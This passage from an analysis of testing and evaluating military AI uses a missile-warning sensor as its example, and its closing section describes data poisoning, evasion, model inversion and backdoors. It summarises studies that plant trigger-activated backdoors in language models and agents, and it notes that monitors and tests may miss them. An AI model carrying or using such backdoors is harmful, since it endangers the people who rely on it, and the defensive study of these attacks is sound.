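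| Track and road testing | Fly the aircraft against simulated launches | Flights are expensive, so testers get few trials |

Replay is less useful for a car than for the sensor. If the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the rest of the recording no longer matches the car's position. Simulation avoids this because the scene changes with the car's actions. The sensor only sounds an alarm, so a replay remains realistic until the pilot turns or releases flares. A drone that chooses its own route would need simulation much earlier, but the CDAO has cautioned that military simulators are not yet ready for testing AI in a mission context.

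Some self-driving systems save extra data when the driver and the AI disagree, because one of them has probably made a mistake. The DAF could copy this for a drone under human supervision. The method would work badly for missile warning, since the crew may never see a missile that the sensor has missed. Road testing also differs from combat because no opponent is studying the system for weaknesses.

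### How shared causes undermine backup systems

A designer who can't make one network reliable enough may add a second and have the system sound the alarm if either detects a missile. When each network misses one missile in 1,000, the pair misses one in a million only if they have no common cause failures.

Engineers can represent shared causes with a simple formula. Let *p* be the rate at which each network fails and *β* the fraction of those failures that come from a cause that defeats both. The chance that both fail is:

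*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

The term *βp* is the rate of shared failures, and the squared term is the chance that both fail independently at the same time. If *p* is 0.001 and *β* is 5 per cent, the total is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 51 in a million.

| Failures with a shared cause | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Same |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times as high |
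| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 51 times as high |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 201 times as high |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times as high |

Even a small overlap removes most of the expected benefit, and it also limits the gain from improving each network. If engineers cut each network's failure rate to one in 10,000, two independent networks would fail together 100 times less often, but two networks with a 5 per cent overlap would fail together only about 10 times less often. A third network would make almost no difference if the shared cause affected it as well.

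A backup can also add false alarms. If each network gives a false alarm once in ten flying hours, a sensor that responds to either could give nearly two in that time, which exceeds the buyer's limit. Requiring both networks to agree would reduce false alarms but nearly double the misses.

Testing can reveal these common-cause failures in combinations of neural networks if the causes occur in the test data, although the National Academies committee says that testing cannot capture them. In 100,000 independent test launches, two independent networks would be expected to fail together about 0.1 times, while networks whose failures overlap by 5 per cent would do so about five times. Two or more joint failures would therefore be strong evidence against independence, and testers would have about a 96 per cent chance of seeing them if the overlap were 5 per cent. Recordings and simulations could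 supply that many launches, though a shared fault in the simulator would distort the result. The committee is right about causes that are missing from the data. For example, tests over desert alone would not show that both networks fail over snow, however many launches they included.

### Pairing a network with rules and an arbiter

NVIDIA's alternative replaces one of the networks with rule-based software and lets an arbiter choose between the two outputs. In a car, for example, the network might plan a route through traffic while the rule-based software calculates the stopping distance from radar readings. If the network's output is to continue and the rule-based software detects an imminent collision, the arbiter would apply the brakes.

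The design is attractive because a network and a set of rules are less likely to make the same mistake than two networks trained on the same recordings. Engineers can also read the rules and trace their errors. But NVIDIA's claim that the combination fails at a rate of 10⁻²ⁿ, or once in a million if *n* is 3, depends on more than the absence of common causes of failure.

The claimed rate depends on the rules being as reliable as the network. The sensor's original rules missed about 3 per cent of launches. If they were paired with a network that misses one in 1,000, both would miss about 30 launches in a million (0.03 × 0.001), even if their misses were completely independent. That is about 33 times better than the network alone, but 30 times worse than the claimed rate.

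The claim also assumes that the arbiter chooses correctly whenever one of the two components is right. If each component fails once in 1,000 cases, exactly one of them will be wrong in about 2,000 cases in a million. An arbiter that chose wrongly in 1 per cent of those 2,000 cases would add 20 failures, while NVIDIA's figure allows only one. To add no more than one failure, the arbiter could choose wrongly in at most one of those 2,000 cases.

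Choosing correctly is easier when one action is usually safe. A car can often slow down when its components produce conflicting outputs, although braking hard on a motorway may cause an accident. A missile-warning sensor has no equally safe default, because false alarms use up flares and lead crews to ignore the warning. An arbiter for this sensor would need its own requirements, including how many false alarms the squadron will accept to avoid one missed missile. Testers would have to focus on cases where the network and the rules give different results.

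### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

In Recommendation 3-3, the National Academies committee asks the DAF to follow a draft international report on AI and functional safety, and to use it as a starting point for adapting its tests. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. ISO/IEC published the finished report in January 2024 as TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It describes risk factors, methods and processes for using AI to carry out a safety function, to control equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and to help engineers design safety functions.

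The missile-warning model belongs to the first category. A car that conventional software can stop belongs to the second, so the document is relevant to designs like NVIDIA's. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the German edition, has the same stated purpose that the committee quoted from the draft, which is to help developers use AI appropriately in safety functions by making them aware of its properties, its risks, the methods available and their limits.

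TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but does not set requirements. A programme office could use it to question a contractor's design, but a contractor could not demonstrate that its sensor complies with it. The standards bodies are working on a three-part successor, TS 22440. According to DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. It will also cover AI that engineers use to verify safety functions, a use that the scope of TR 5469 does not mention. Part 2 will contain guidance, and Part 3 will contain examples. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026.

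## Continuous evaluation after deployment

Functional safety standards help engineers judge a design before it enters service. Once squadrons are flying with the missile-warning sensor, someone has to check whether it still works and update the model if it doesn't. The National Academies committee describes this work as a cycle in the Air Force report. The aircraft records the sensor's inputs and responses. If the sensor's behaviour changes, specialists collect and label the recordings and retrain the model. Testers check the new version in old and new conditions, an official approves it, and crews install it.

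### The monitoring and retraining cycle

Commercial products can run much of this cycle, but the committee knew of none that would suit the DAF without changes. Many are designed for a constant, fast connection, often to a commercial cloud, and most Air Force units would not have such a connection in a crisis. The table lists the main gaps the committee described in 2023. It also shows how the committee's warning about lost connections applies to the sensor.

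| Step | What the DAF lacked | What happens if links are cut |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument the aircraft | Data stored in formats that AI developers can readily use | Recordings fill the aircraft's storage |
| Detect a deviation | Staff and equipment for monitoring in operational units | A central monitor receives no data, so monitoring must happen on the aircraft or at its base |
| Recover the data | Established routes from aircraft to training centres | Examples of failures stay at the forward base |
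| Label the data | Rigorous tools for creating and tracking datasets | Specialist labellers cannot see the recordings |
| Retrain | Training infrastructure suited to scattered bases | The base needs its own computers and experts, or keeps the old model |
| Test on old and new conditions | Simulators that can keep pace with updates | The base has the new recordings but may lack the old ones |
| Approve | A settled process for urgent changes to models | The official who can accept the risk may be out of contact |
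| Redeploy | Standard computing hardware across aircraft | Bases end up with different versions |

Even a working link may be too slow. If each of the sensor's 100 frames a second takes up two megabytes, an hour of flying produces 720 gigabytes, which would take almost a week to send at ten megabits a second. Ten seconds of video around an alarm would take only about 27 minutes. But an aircraft that saves video only around alarms loses the video of any launches the sensor missed, so it should also save some clips at random.

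Units that retrain a model in the field would send their updates to a central system when a link is available. The committee compares this to federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares changes to the model instead of the recordings. A model with 25 million weights takes up about 100 megabytes, which the same link could carry in 80 seconds. But if the central system combines updates from a desert base and an Arctic base that have each adapted the sensor to local conditions, the result is a new version of the model that neither base has tested.

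Field retraining also makes it harder to hide test data from the people who retrain the model. "Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems," chapter 4 of the National Academies' 2023 Air Force report, suggests placing some trained testers in operational units. These testers could keep the withheld recordings at the base.

The committee also asks the DAF to learn from its existing procedures for urgent changes. Units with electronic warfare equipment, for example, can request emergency reprogramming. The comparison is useful but limited, because adding an enemy radar to a list normally leaves the other entries alone, while retraining can change a model's response to anything it has learned. A fast procedure for models would therefore need more retesting under previously tested conditions.

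Hardware adds to the work of testing because AI models usually need specialised processors, and the space, weight and power available for them vary greatly between aircraft. The committee recommends a small number of modular computing designs, which would lower costs and give testers fewer configurations to check.

### Tracking inputs, outputs and attributions

At the Army workshop, Ankur Taly of Google explained that engineers usually detect changes in a model's circumstances by comparing a recent period with a reference period, such as the original test. They may track the model's inputs, such as the brightness of the scene, or its outputs, such as the share of frames it labels "missile".

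According to the National Academies record, Taly thought that these comparisons work poorly for inputs that can be represented in several ways. They can also raise an alert over a large change that does not affect performance, and fail to detect a change in how two inputs vary together. Output counts are also hard to interpret for the missile-warning sensor, because fewer alarms may mean that it is missing missiles or that the enemy is firing fewer.

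Taly recommended tracking feature attributions, which measure how much each input contributed to the model's score. His preferred way to calculate them was integrated gradients, a method he had helped to develop. It starts from a baseline that contains no information, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input. Along the way, it measures how strongly the score responds to each input. The attribution for input *i* is:

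IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

*F* is the model's score, *x* the real input and *x*′ the baseline. α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, so the integral is the score's average sensitivity to input *i* along the line between them. The attributions add up to the difference between the real input's score and the baseline's.

Suppose a very simple model uses the brightness of a spot (*b*), its rate of growth (*g*) and the temperature of the camera (*c*), each scaled from 0 to 1:

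*F* = 0.8*bg* + 0.02*c*

The sensor sounds the alarm if the score reaches 0.4, and the baseline is zero for all three inputs. At any point on the line, the score's sensitivity to brightness is 0.8α*g*. This averages 0.4*g*, so the attribution for brightness is 0.4*bg*. Growth gets the same attribution, and camera temperature gets 0.02*c*.

| | Reference launch | Hotter camera | Launch seen through haze |
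|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, growth, camera temperature | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 |
| Attribution to brightness | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.180 |
| Attribution to growth | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.180 |
| Attribution to camera temperature | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Score | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.364 |
| Alarm? | Yes | Yes | No |

The attributions show that haze matters and camera temperature hardly does. A monitor that tracked inputs would rank the hot camera as the bigger problem, because camera temperature changes by 0.7 and brightness by only 0.4. The model multiplies growth by brightness, so the attribution to growth also falls in haze, even though growth itself hasn't changed.

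In the same model, monitoring each input separately can miss a change in the correlation between inputs. Suppose half the spots in the reference period had brightness and growth of 0.9, and the other half had 0.1 for both. Later, every spot has 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. Each input still takes each value half the time, so separate checks don't detect the change. But the attribution to brightness, previously either 0.324 or 0.004, is now always 0.036. Checking outputs would also detect the change, since no spot now triggers an alarm.

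Ablation removes one input at a time to see how the score changes. Taly thought it took a lot of computation and was misleading when inputs interact. In the reference launch, removing either brightness or growth lowers the score by 0.648, so the two drops add up to about twice the whole score.

Integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to any input that equals its baseline value. If the baseline is black, and black means cold in an infrared image, a model could rely on a cold patch of sky that receives no attribution. Approximating the integral with 50 steps for all 100 frames a second would also take 5,000 gradient calculations a second, so an aircraft would probably have to analyse only a sample of them. For images, engineers would also need to group the pixels, for example into the spot and its background. The workshop record has no measurements of how often attribution monitoring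 finds real faults that simpler checks miss.

### What monitoring misses without true labels

A fixed model's outputs and attributions depend only on its inputs, so none of these methods can detect a change in the right answers if the inputs look the same as before. Suppose the sensor has learned to ignore burning vehicles, and the enemy introduces a missile whose exhaust looks just like a burning vehicle. If fires are common and these launches are rare, the inputs, outputs and attributions will all look normal while the sensor ignores every such missile.

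Attributions also show which features influence the model's output, and these may differ from the features that should. If flicker is the only feature that distinguishes the new missile from a fire, but the model doesn't use it, the attribution for flicker will stay at zero.

Measuring errors requires knowing the true label. Crews can often confirm a false alarm by checking afterwards that nobody fired, but they may never learn about a missed missile. Engineers will therefore learn more about false alarms than about misses from the labels collected in ordinary flying.

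A squadron could get a better sample by regularly flying the sensor against simulated launches. Suppose the sensor normally detects 99 per cent of them, crews test it on 30 a month, and two or more misses trigger a full retest. If detection fell to 90 per cent, the monthly check would have about an 82 per cent chance of triggering a retest. A fall to 97 per cent would triple the number of missed missiles, but the chance of a retest would be only 23 per cent. Even if the sensor still detected 99 per cent, it would have about a 36 per cent chance of triggering at least one unnecessary retest each year.

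### Testing each update

Once engineers have retrained the model, testers must decide how much of the original testing to repeat. The National Academies committee wants a "mini-OT" before each substantive update to a mission-critical or safety-critical system, especially one that can lead directly to lethal effects. This operational test should be as quick as the mission allows and involve people who tested the original version. For the sensor, aircrew might fly the new version over snow and repeat the desert cases in a simulator.

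The committee does not define "substantive", and the size of a change does not always predict its effects. Adding 200 snow recordings to a training set of 100,000 may alter every weight in the model. Rewriting the whole cockpit display does not change what the model detects, but it might slow the crew's response.

The committee has good reasons to expect most later versions to need less testing. By the fourth version, testers have labelled data, automated tools, a list of known weaknesses and an earlier model for comparison. These make each test quicker to run, but they don't make the new weights safer. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests.

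Repeating the full test after every update would take up a large share of available test flights. Twelve updates a year at 299 failure-free trials each would require 3,588 trials, or 359 flights if each flight provides ten launches. The 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base, which tests aircraft and their systems, flies a little over 1,900 test missions a year, so testing one sensor would use nearly a fifth of them. If conditions within each flight were so similar that its ten launches counted as one independent trial, the sensor would need 3,588 flights, almost twice the wing's annual total.

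Even if every version of the sensor detected 99.9 per cent of launches, the programme would have less than a 3 per cent chance of completing all 3,588 trials without a miss. A programme with monthly updates therefore has to allow some misses or reuse evidence from earlier tests.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a way to decide which test evidence to reuse. Each piece of evidence would have an expiry date, a record of the configuration tested and a list of the components the result depends on. Changing a component would invalidate only the evidence that depends on it. For example, new weights would invalidate the sensor's detection results but not the test of whether its mounting survives vibration. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice. It also relies on engineers listing the dependencies correctly, which is difficult when, for example, a larger model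 might slow the processor and delay the alarm.

### What regression testing and simulation can save

Regression testing saves the most work when testers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings. Suppose they have recordings of 20,000 launches, of which the old version misses 200. The new version detects 60 of those but misses 15 that the old one caught. Testers need to examine only the 75 recordings where the two versions differ. If 12 of the 15 new misses involve low sun over desert, they know to fly the next tests in those conditions.

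This comparison requires no flying and can reveal changes too small to see in 299 live trials. It cannot cover conditions that nobody has recorded. It also loses value if the contractor sees the results every month and chooses versions that do well on those particular recordings, so testers need to keep adding new recordings.

Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving there are none. If the simulated sensor misses a missile at a certain sun angle, testers can check that angle in flight. If it detects 10,000 simulated missiles, the result may only show that simulated exhaust is easier to detect than real exhaust. The committee points to the Missile Defense Agency, which connects real hardware to its simulations. Doing the same with the sensor would test its actual processor and timing, although the scene would still be artificial.

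One reasonable plan would be to fly all 299 trials for the first version and 59 for each of the next 11, and to replay the full set of recordings for every update. That would take 948 live trials, about a quarter of 3,588. Fifty-nine successes alone show only a 95 per cent detection rate, so the argument for 99 per cent would depend on the replays. Testers could check whether the replays are reliable enough to support that claim by recording the 59 live launches and running the recordings through the model on the ground. If the results differ, the programme needs more flights.

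The programme could also release updates less often. Fully testing four updates a year would take 1,196 trials, but a squadron might wait three months for a correction. The wider dispute over how quickly the military should field AI includes whether that delay is safer than a lightly tested update.

### Fielding early or waiting

Benjamin Harvey of AI Squared and Johns Hopkins University argued at the Army workshop that models should reach users early. He had been chief of operations for data science at the National Security Agency, where models did well in experiments but often failed to reach analysts. He said two out of three AI projects fail, partly because organisations focus on building models and neglect fitting them into existing software. The National Academies record gives no source for that figure.

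Harvey recommended what he called observational studies, in which data scientists train a model, give it to a few users and watch them for several weeks, then improve the model and release it more widely. Aaron Luttman replied that moving faster requires users to have more confidence in the system beforehand. Harvey thought the studies would help build that confidence because users take part in development. Luttman later cited Harvey's talk when he suggested that the Army bring AI and its users together as early as possible.

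The Air Force committee makes a similar case for an approach it calls "field to learn". A certified team would first test a system rigorously on the bench. User feedback would then guide improvements, and each update would be tested too. Learning from use is necessary even after longer laboratory tests, because models will still be used in unfamiliar conditions. One speaker told the committee that a system might perform so well that leaders would choose to field it without fully trusting or understanding it.

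How much users can learn from early release depends on how often errors occur and whether anyone notices them. If ten analysts each check 50 images a day for 15 days, they will see 7,500 results. A fault that affects one image in 1,000 should appear seven or eight times, and the analysts can correct it. Ten aircraft with the new missile-warning sensor may not meet a single missile in that time, and the first error could destroy one of them.

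The committee recommends leaning towards caution until the DAF's testers, programme offices and operational units have more experience with AI, but it doesn't want caution to unduly constrain the DAF or become an excuse for slowness. It calls for much greater rigour for mission-critical and safety-critical systems than for others, which seems more useful than one speed for all AI. The analysts' tool could go to a few users after a short test, while the sensor should pass its operational test before it is fielded.

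Engineers could still collect field data from the sensor before relying on it. They could run the new model alongside the old software and record its outputs without showing them to the crew. This would reveal false alarms and show where the two systems differ. Crews would be no worse protected than before, as long as the new software did not interfere with the old.

### The balance in current Pentagon policy

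Pentagon policy in 2026 emphasises speed more than the committee did. The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy as a memo on 9 January. It was one of three memos that day, according to *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The summary describes a programme of rapid experimentation with commercial models, wider access to data and new criteria for evaluating AI.

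ZDNet Korea's *"완벽보다 속도"... 美 전쟁부, 30일 내 AI 배포 '속도전' 선언* (2026) reported that the department must put the latest commercial models on its internal networks within 30 days of their release. A new board can waive requirements that obstruct AI, unless they are set by law. The board might therefore be able to waive some of the AI-specific procedures in DoD Manual 5000.101, which are department policy, but it could not waive operational tests required by statute.

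Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department would now treat as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also ordered the CDAO to set measures of deployment speed for the department's main AI projects and report on them at least monthly.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* quotes the memo's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The article objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. Delay can be dangerous, since a squadron waiting for the snow update must keep flying with a sensor that misses missiles. But a manager who reports deployment speed every month has a reason to shorten a retest. The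 department could reduce that pressure by also requiring a report on how each fielded version performs on newly labelled data.

President Trump's national security memo of June 2026 gives assurance more prominence. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists assurance as one of four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Under the memo, AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Biden administration relied on voluntary testing of the most advanced models through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian standards body. The new policy brings testing in-house and makes assurance part of the contract. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the standard precise, but testers still need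 a number and a set of conditions to check whether a system is "reliable enough".

The June memo also bars companies from changing AI models in military use without prior approval, according to Chen (2026) in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*. This should help keep the version in service the same as the one testers examined, and officials could require a "mini-OT" before they approve a change. The rule could also delay an urgent correction if officials have no fast way to approve it.

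US Central Command has already used a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude, in war. It used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). This shows that commanders were willing to rely on the system, but not how often it was right. To evaluate it after fielding, testers would need to know what the model produced, which version produced it, what the operator did and what turned out to be true. Software can record the first three automatically, but somebody has to investigate the fourth, including when the model found nothing.

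## Adversarial corruption of models

A model may miss something because of an ordinary error or because an enemy caused the failure. The Air Force asked the committee for examples of "AI corruption". The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), chapter 5 of the Air Force report, responds to that request.

The committee knew of no standard definition of AI corruption, so it wrote one. The definition covers deliberate or accidental manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software that causes missing, wrong or misleading results, stops the system from working, or exposes hidden information used to build it. Examples include fog that distorts a camera's view and a break-in at the computer that runs the model. Most of the chapter is about deliberate attacks, which are harder to test for than natural causes such as weather because an enemy will look for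 the conditions in which a sensor fails.

The committee thinks conventional cyberattacks are often a greater threat than attacks on the model. An intruder who can switch off the missile-warning sensor's alarm does not need to fool its model.

### What an attacker must reach

| Stage | Attack | What the attacker must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning: corrupting the data so that the resulting model misbehaves | The recordings or labels, or the scenes that the DAF records |
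| Training data, then use | Backdoor: planting hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger | The training data first, and later the scene in front of the sensor |
| Model | Tampering with the weights or the software around them | The contractor's or the DAF's computers, or a component that either of them downloads |
| Model | Inversion: working out what the training data contained from the model's answers | The model's outputs for many inputs |
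| Data in use | Evasion: altering what the model receives so that it gives a wrong output | The scene, or the link between the camera and the model |

An enemy can poison training data without breaking into DAF systems. If it knows that DAF aircraft are filming its exercises, it can stage misleading scenes, which the DAF may then use to train models. The committee considers backdoors "particularly insidious". In the kind it describes, the attacker leaves the training labels correct, so a person who checks them finds nothing wrong.

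At the model stage, the committee is most concerned about open-source software, which may contain an enemy's code or flaws that only the enemy knows about. Model inversion can reveal a model's weaknesses without changing the model. If an enemy learned that a sensor's training data included no snow, it would know to fire where there is snow.

Evasion works because a model adds up evidence from thousands of inputs. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the total falls by 1 (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.01, so tests with random noise reveal little about how a model will respond to a deliberate attack. Access also matters, because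 the attacker needs to know the sign of each weight or have a similar model to study.

### Whether protected systems are safe

In Finding 5-1, the committee says that existing research considers attacks that require unimpeded access to the model, and that such attacks are "unlikely to be practical" against the protections in deployed DAF systems. This description of the research is too sweeping, because later in the same chapter the committee describes attacks that don't need this access, including inversion and changes to the environment. It adds that an attacker may be able to develop an attack on an accessible model and use it against a protected one, which researchers call transferability. For example, if a sensor's contractor started from a public image model, an enemy could download the same model and develop attacks on it.

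In the summary of the Air Force report, the National Academies committee warns that some attacks, such as backdoors, "may be undetectable before they trigger" even with the best test technology available. This warning seems to conflict with Finding 5-1.

Both statements can be true, but only if Finding 5-1 is limited to attacks on a finished model. Passwords, guards and encrypted links protect a finished model on an aircraft. A backdoor enters earlier, with the training data, and the contractor unknowingly delivers it as part of the model. The enemy then only has to put the trigger where the sensor will detect it. A programme manager who applied Finding 5-1 to every kind of attack might make the serious mistake of deciding that a well-guarded system needs no protection against backdoors.

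The committee calls testing against all possible triggers intractable. Even if testers knew that the trigger was an 8-by-8 grid of black and white squares, they would have 2⁶⁴ possible patterns to try, which would take about 585,000 years at a million patterns a second. A model may respond to near matches, which would shorten the search, but testers wouldn't normally know that the trigger was a grid.

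Ordinary performance tests don't help detect backdoors either. A sensor with one could pass 299 test launches, or 2,995, if none included the trigger. The independent test set required by DoD Manual 5000.101 has the same limitation.

The committee proposes making backdoors hard to plant and monitoring fielded systems for degraded performance. Testers would make a model fail through a simulated backdoor and check that the monitor detects the failure. Monitoring suits an attack that causes many errors over time. It is less useful to a pilot, because the first triggered failure might be to miss the missile that hits the aircraft. The committee also describes watchdog software that takes control when an AI system's output goes outside preset limits. This could stop a drone from flying too low, but it would not catch a sensor that wrongly reports "no missile", because that output is within normal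 limits.

### How much poisoned data is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on more text. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, aiming to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

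The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 for every size of model, while 100 documents did not work. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data. At 0.1 per cent, a rate used in earlier research, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents.

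Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they further trained a finished 8-billion-parameter model, which is closer to what a defence contractor might do with a commercial model. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The experiments have limits. Gibberish is easy to produce and measure, and a more complex attack may need more data. In a separate test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make one of today's largest models steal data.

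A newer experiment addresses some of these limits. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then put each model through three stages of clean training to turn it into an agent that runs commands on a computer. They counted the attack as successful if the finished agent produced a harmful command when given the trigger.

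| Model size | Success with a trigger that can occur naturally | Success with a rare trigger that the attacker must plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures come from the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues counted a test prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so a success rate as low as about 8 per cent per attempt could produce the 92.7 per cent figure. Even an 8 per cent rate would be alarming in a system that people use all day.

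The poisoned models gave almost no sign of the backdoor when the trigger was absent, producing the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. After the first stage of training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, and a clean model scored 58.3 per cent. These results strongly support the committee's warning, at least for language models of this size.

The main experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack on the largest model still sometimes worked at a poison rate of 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens. An attacker who can insert only a small amount of poisoned text might therefore succeed occasionally, but probably not reliably.

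An attacker who only wants to make a model worse is easier to catch. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C*ε*ᵃ*

Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and ε is the corrupted share of the training data. *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If *a* were 1.5, for example, ten times as much corrupted text would do about 32 times as much damage. Testers can measure the damage with clean data withheld from the developer, and the committee recommends such tests as a defence against some attacks.

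### Supply chains and retraining

The missile-warning model would probably learn from infrared recordings that the DAF or its contractor had collected. An enemy could not corrupt those recordings by publishing text on the web. The risk is greater if the contractor starts with a public dataset or a model trained on one.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, includes an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M for about $60. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, so 0.01 per cent is about 40,000 images. The attack is possible because the collection lists web addresses instead of storing the images, and the content at an address can change after the curators have checked it. Developers can defend against this by recording a digital fingerprint of each file when it is checked and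 rejecting any later file that doesn't match. This doesn't protect against files that were already harmful when the curators checked them.

Text data may be just as exposed to poisoning. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of a typical training dataset for language models. That is a larger share than in Hu and colleagues' main experiment.

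Retraining a model gives an enemy another opportunity to corrupt it. Recordings from combat are valuable because they show real conditions, but the enemy controls part of what the cameras see. The National Academies committee calls this an inherent trade-off. A squadron that retrains its sensor's model every month therefore needs to know where each recording came from and who labelled it, and should keep an earlier version of the model to revert to if necessary.

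None of these attackers would need access to the finished model, so Finding 5-1 is no reason to feel reassured about them. The evidence since 2023 supports the committee's warning about backdoors much more strongly than it supports a general belief that protected systems are safe.

### Evasion outside the laboratory

There is less evidence about physical attacks on fielded systems. The committee cites a well-known experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that a model classified them as speed limit signs. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a programme description from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, later work confirmed the theoretical risk from physical patches that fool a model. But researchers usually test these patches under "relatively pristine control", and nobody has demonstrated such attacks in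 operational settings. DARPA concludes that the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown.

An attack that works on single images may have little effect on a whole system. Suppose a painted pattern hides a vehicle from a drone's model in 90 per cent of frames. If the drone takes 20 frames and the model's errors are independent from frame to frame, it still has an 88 per cent chance of detecting the vehicle at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). But if all 20 frames come from the same angle in the same light, the model may miss the vehicle in all of them, and the chance could be as low as 10 per cent. A laboratory test on separate photographs would not show which case is closer to reality.

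DARPA's account is consistent with Finding 5-1 but does not confirm it. Physical attacks may be impractical in combat, or researchers may not have tested them there. A programme office would need to run trials with its own sensor at realistic distances and angles before relying on either explanation.

### Robustness and accuracy

In Finding 5-2, the committee says that models often perform worse as they become more robust to attack, and that nobody understands this trade-off well even on standard research datasets. It also considers those datasets inadequate for simulating operational attacks.

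The trade-off can arise because some useful clues are easy to manipulate. Suppose a faint flicker helps the sensor recognise distant missiles, but a small change to the exhaust can disguise the flicker. If engineers trained the model to ignore flicker, it would be harder to fool but would miss some distant missiles that nobody had disguised.

Suppose the ordinary model detects 99 per cent of normal launches and 40 per cent of disguised ones, while the robust model detects 96 and 80 per cent. If *a* is the share of launches that the enemy disguises, the two models detect the same number when:

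0.99(1 − *a*) + 0.40*a* = 0.96(1 − *a*) + 0.80*a*

This gives *a* ≈ 0.07, so the robust model is better if the enemy disguises more than about 7 per cent of its launches. The DAF cannot estimate that share from past flights alone, because the enemy may disguise more launches once it learns that the DAF is using the ordinary model.

The committee also cites a comparison of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, before and after the company added guardrails against misuse, and concludes that wrong answers became much more likely at the same level of availability. The graph it reproduces is a calibration curve, which compares the probability a model assigns to an answer with how often such answers are right. The curve shows that GPT-4 became overconfident in part of the range, but not that it gave more wrong answers overall. Overconfidence is a problem for anyone who relies on the model's stated confidence,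 but it is weak evidence of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

Defences may also fail against new attacks. In adversarial training, engineers create examples that fool the model, label them correctly, add them to the training data, and repeat the process with the new model. This can make the model more robust to similar examples, but a model trained on small changes in brightness may still fail when the enemy covers part of a launcher with a patterned panel. The committee adds that too much of this training might let an enemy use inversion to find out which attacks the DAF has prepared for.

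In evasion, the order of events favours the attacker, because the DAF has to field a model before the enemy designs an attack on it. Souly and colleagues point out that in poisoning it favours the defender, who can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned examples. The DAF can use that advantage only if it keeps the training data and has the right to examine it.

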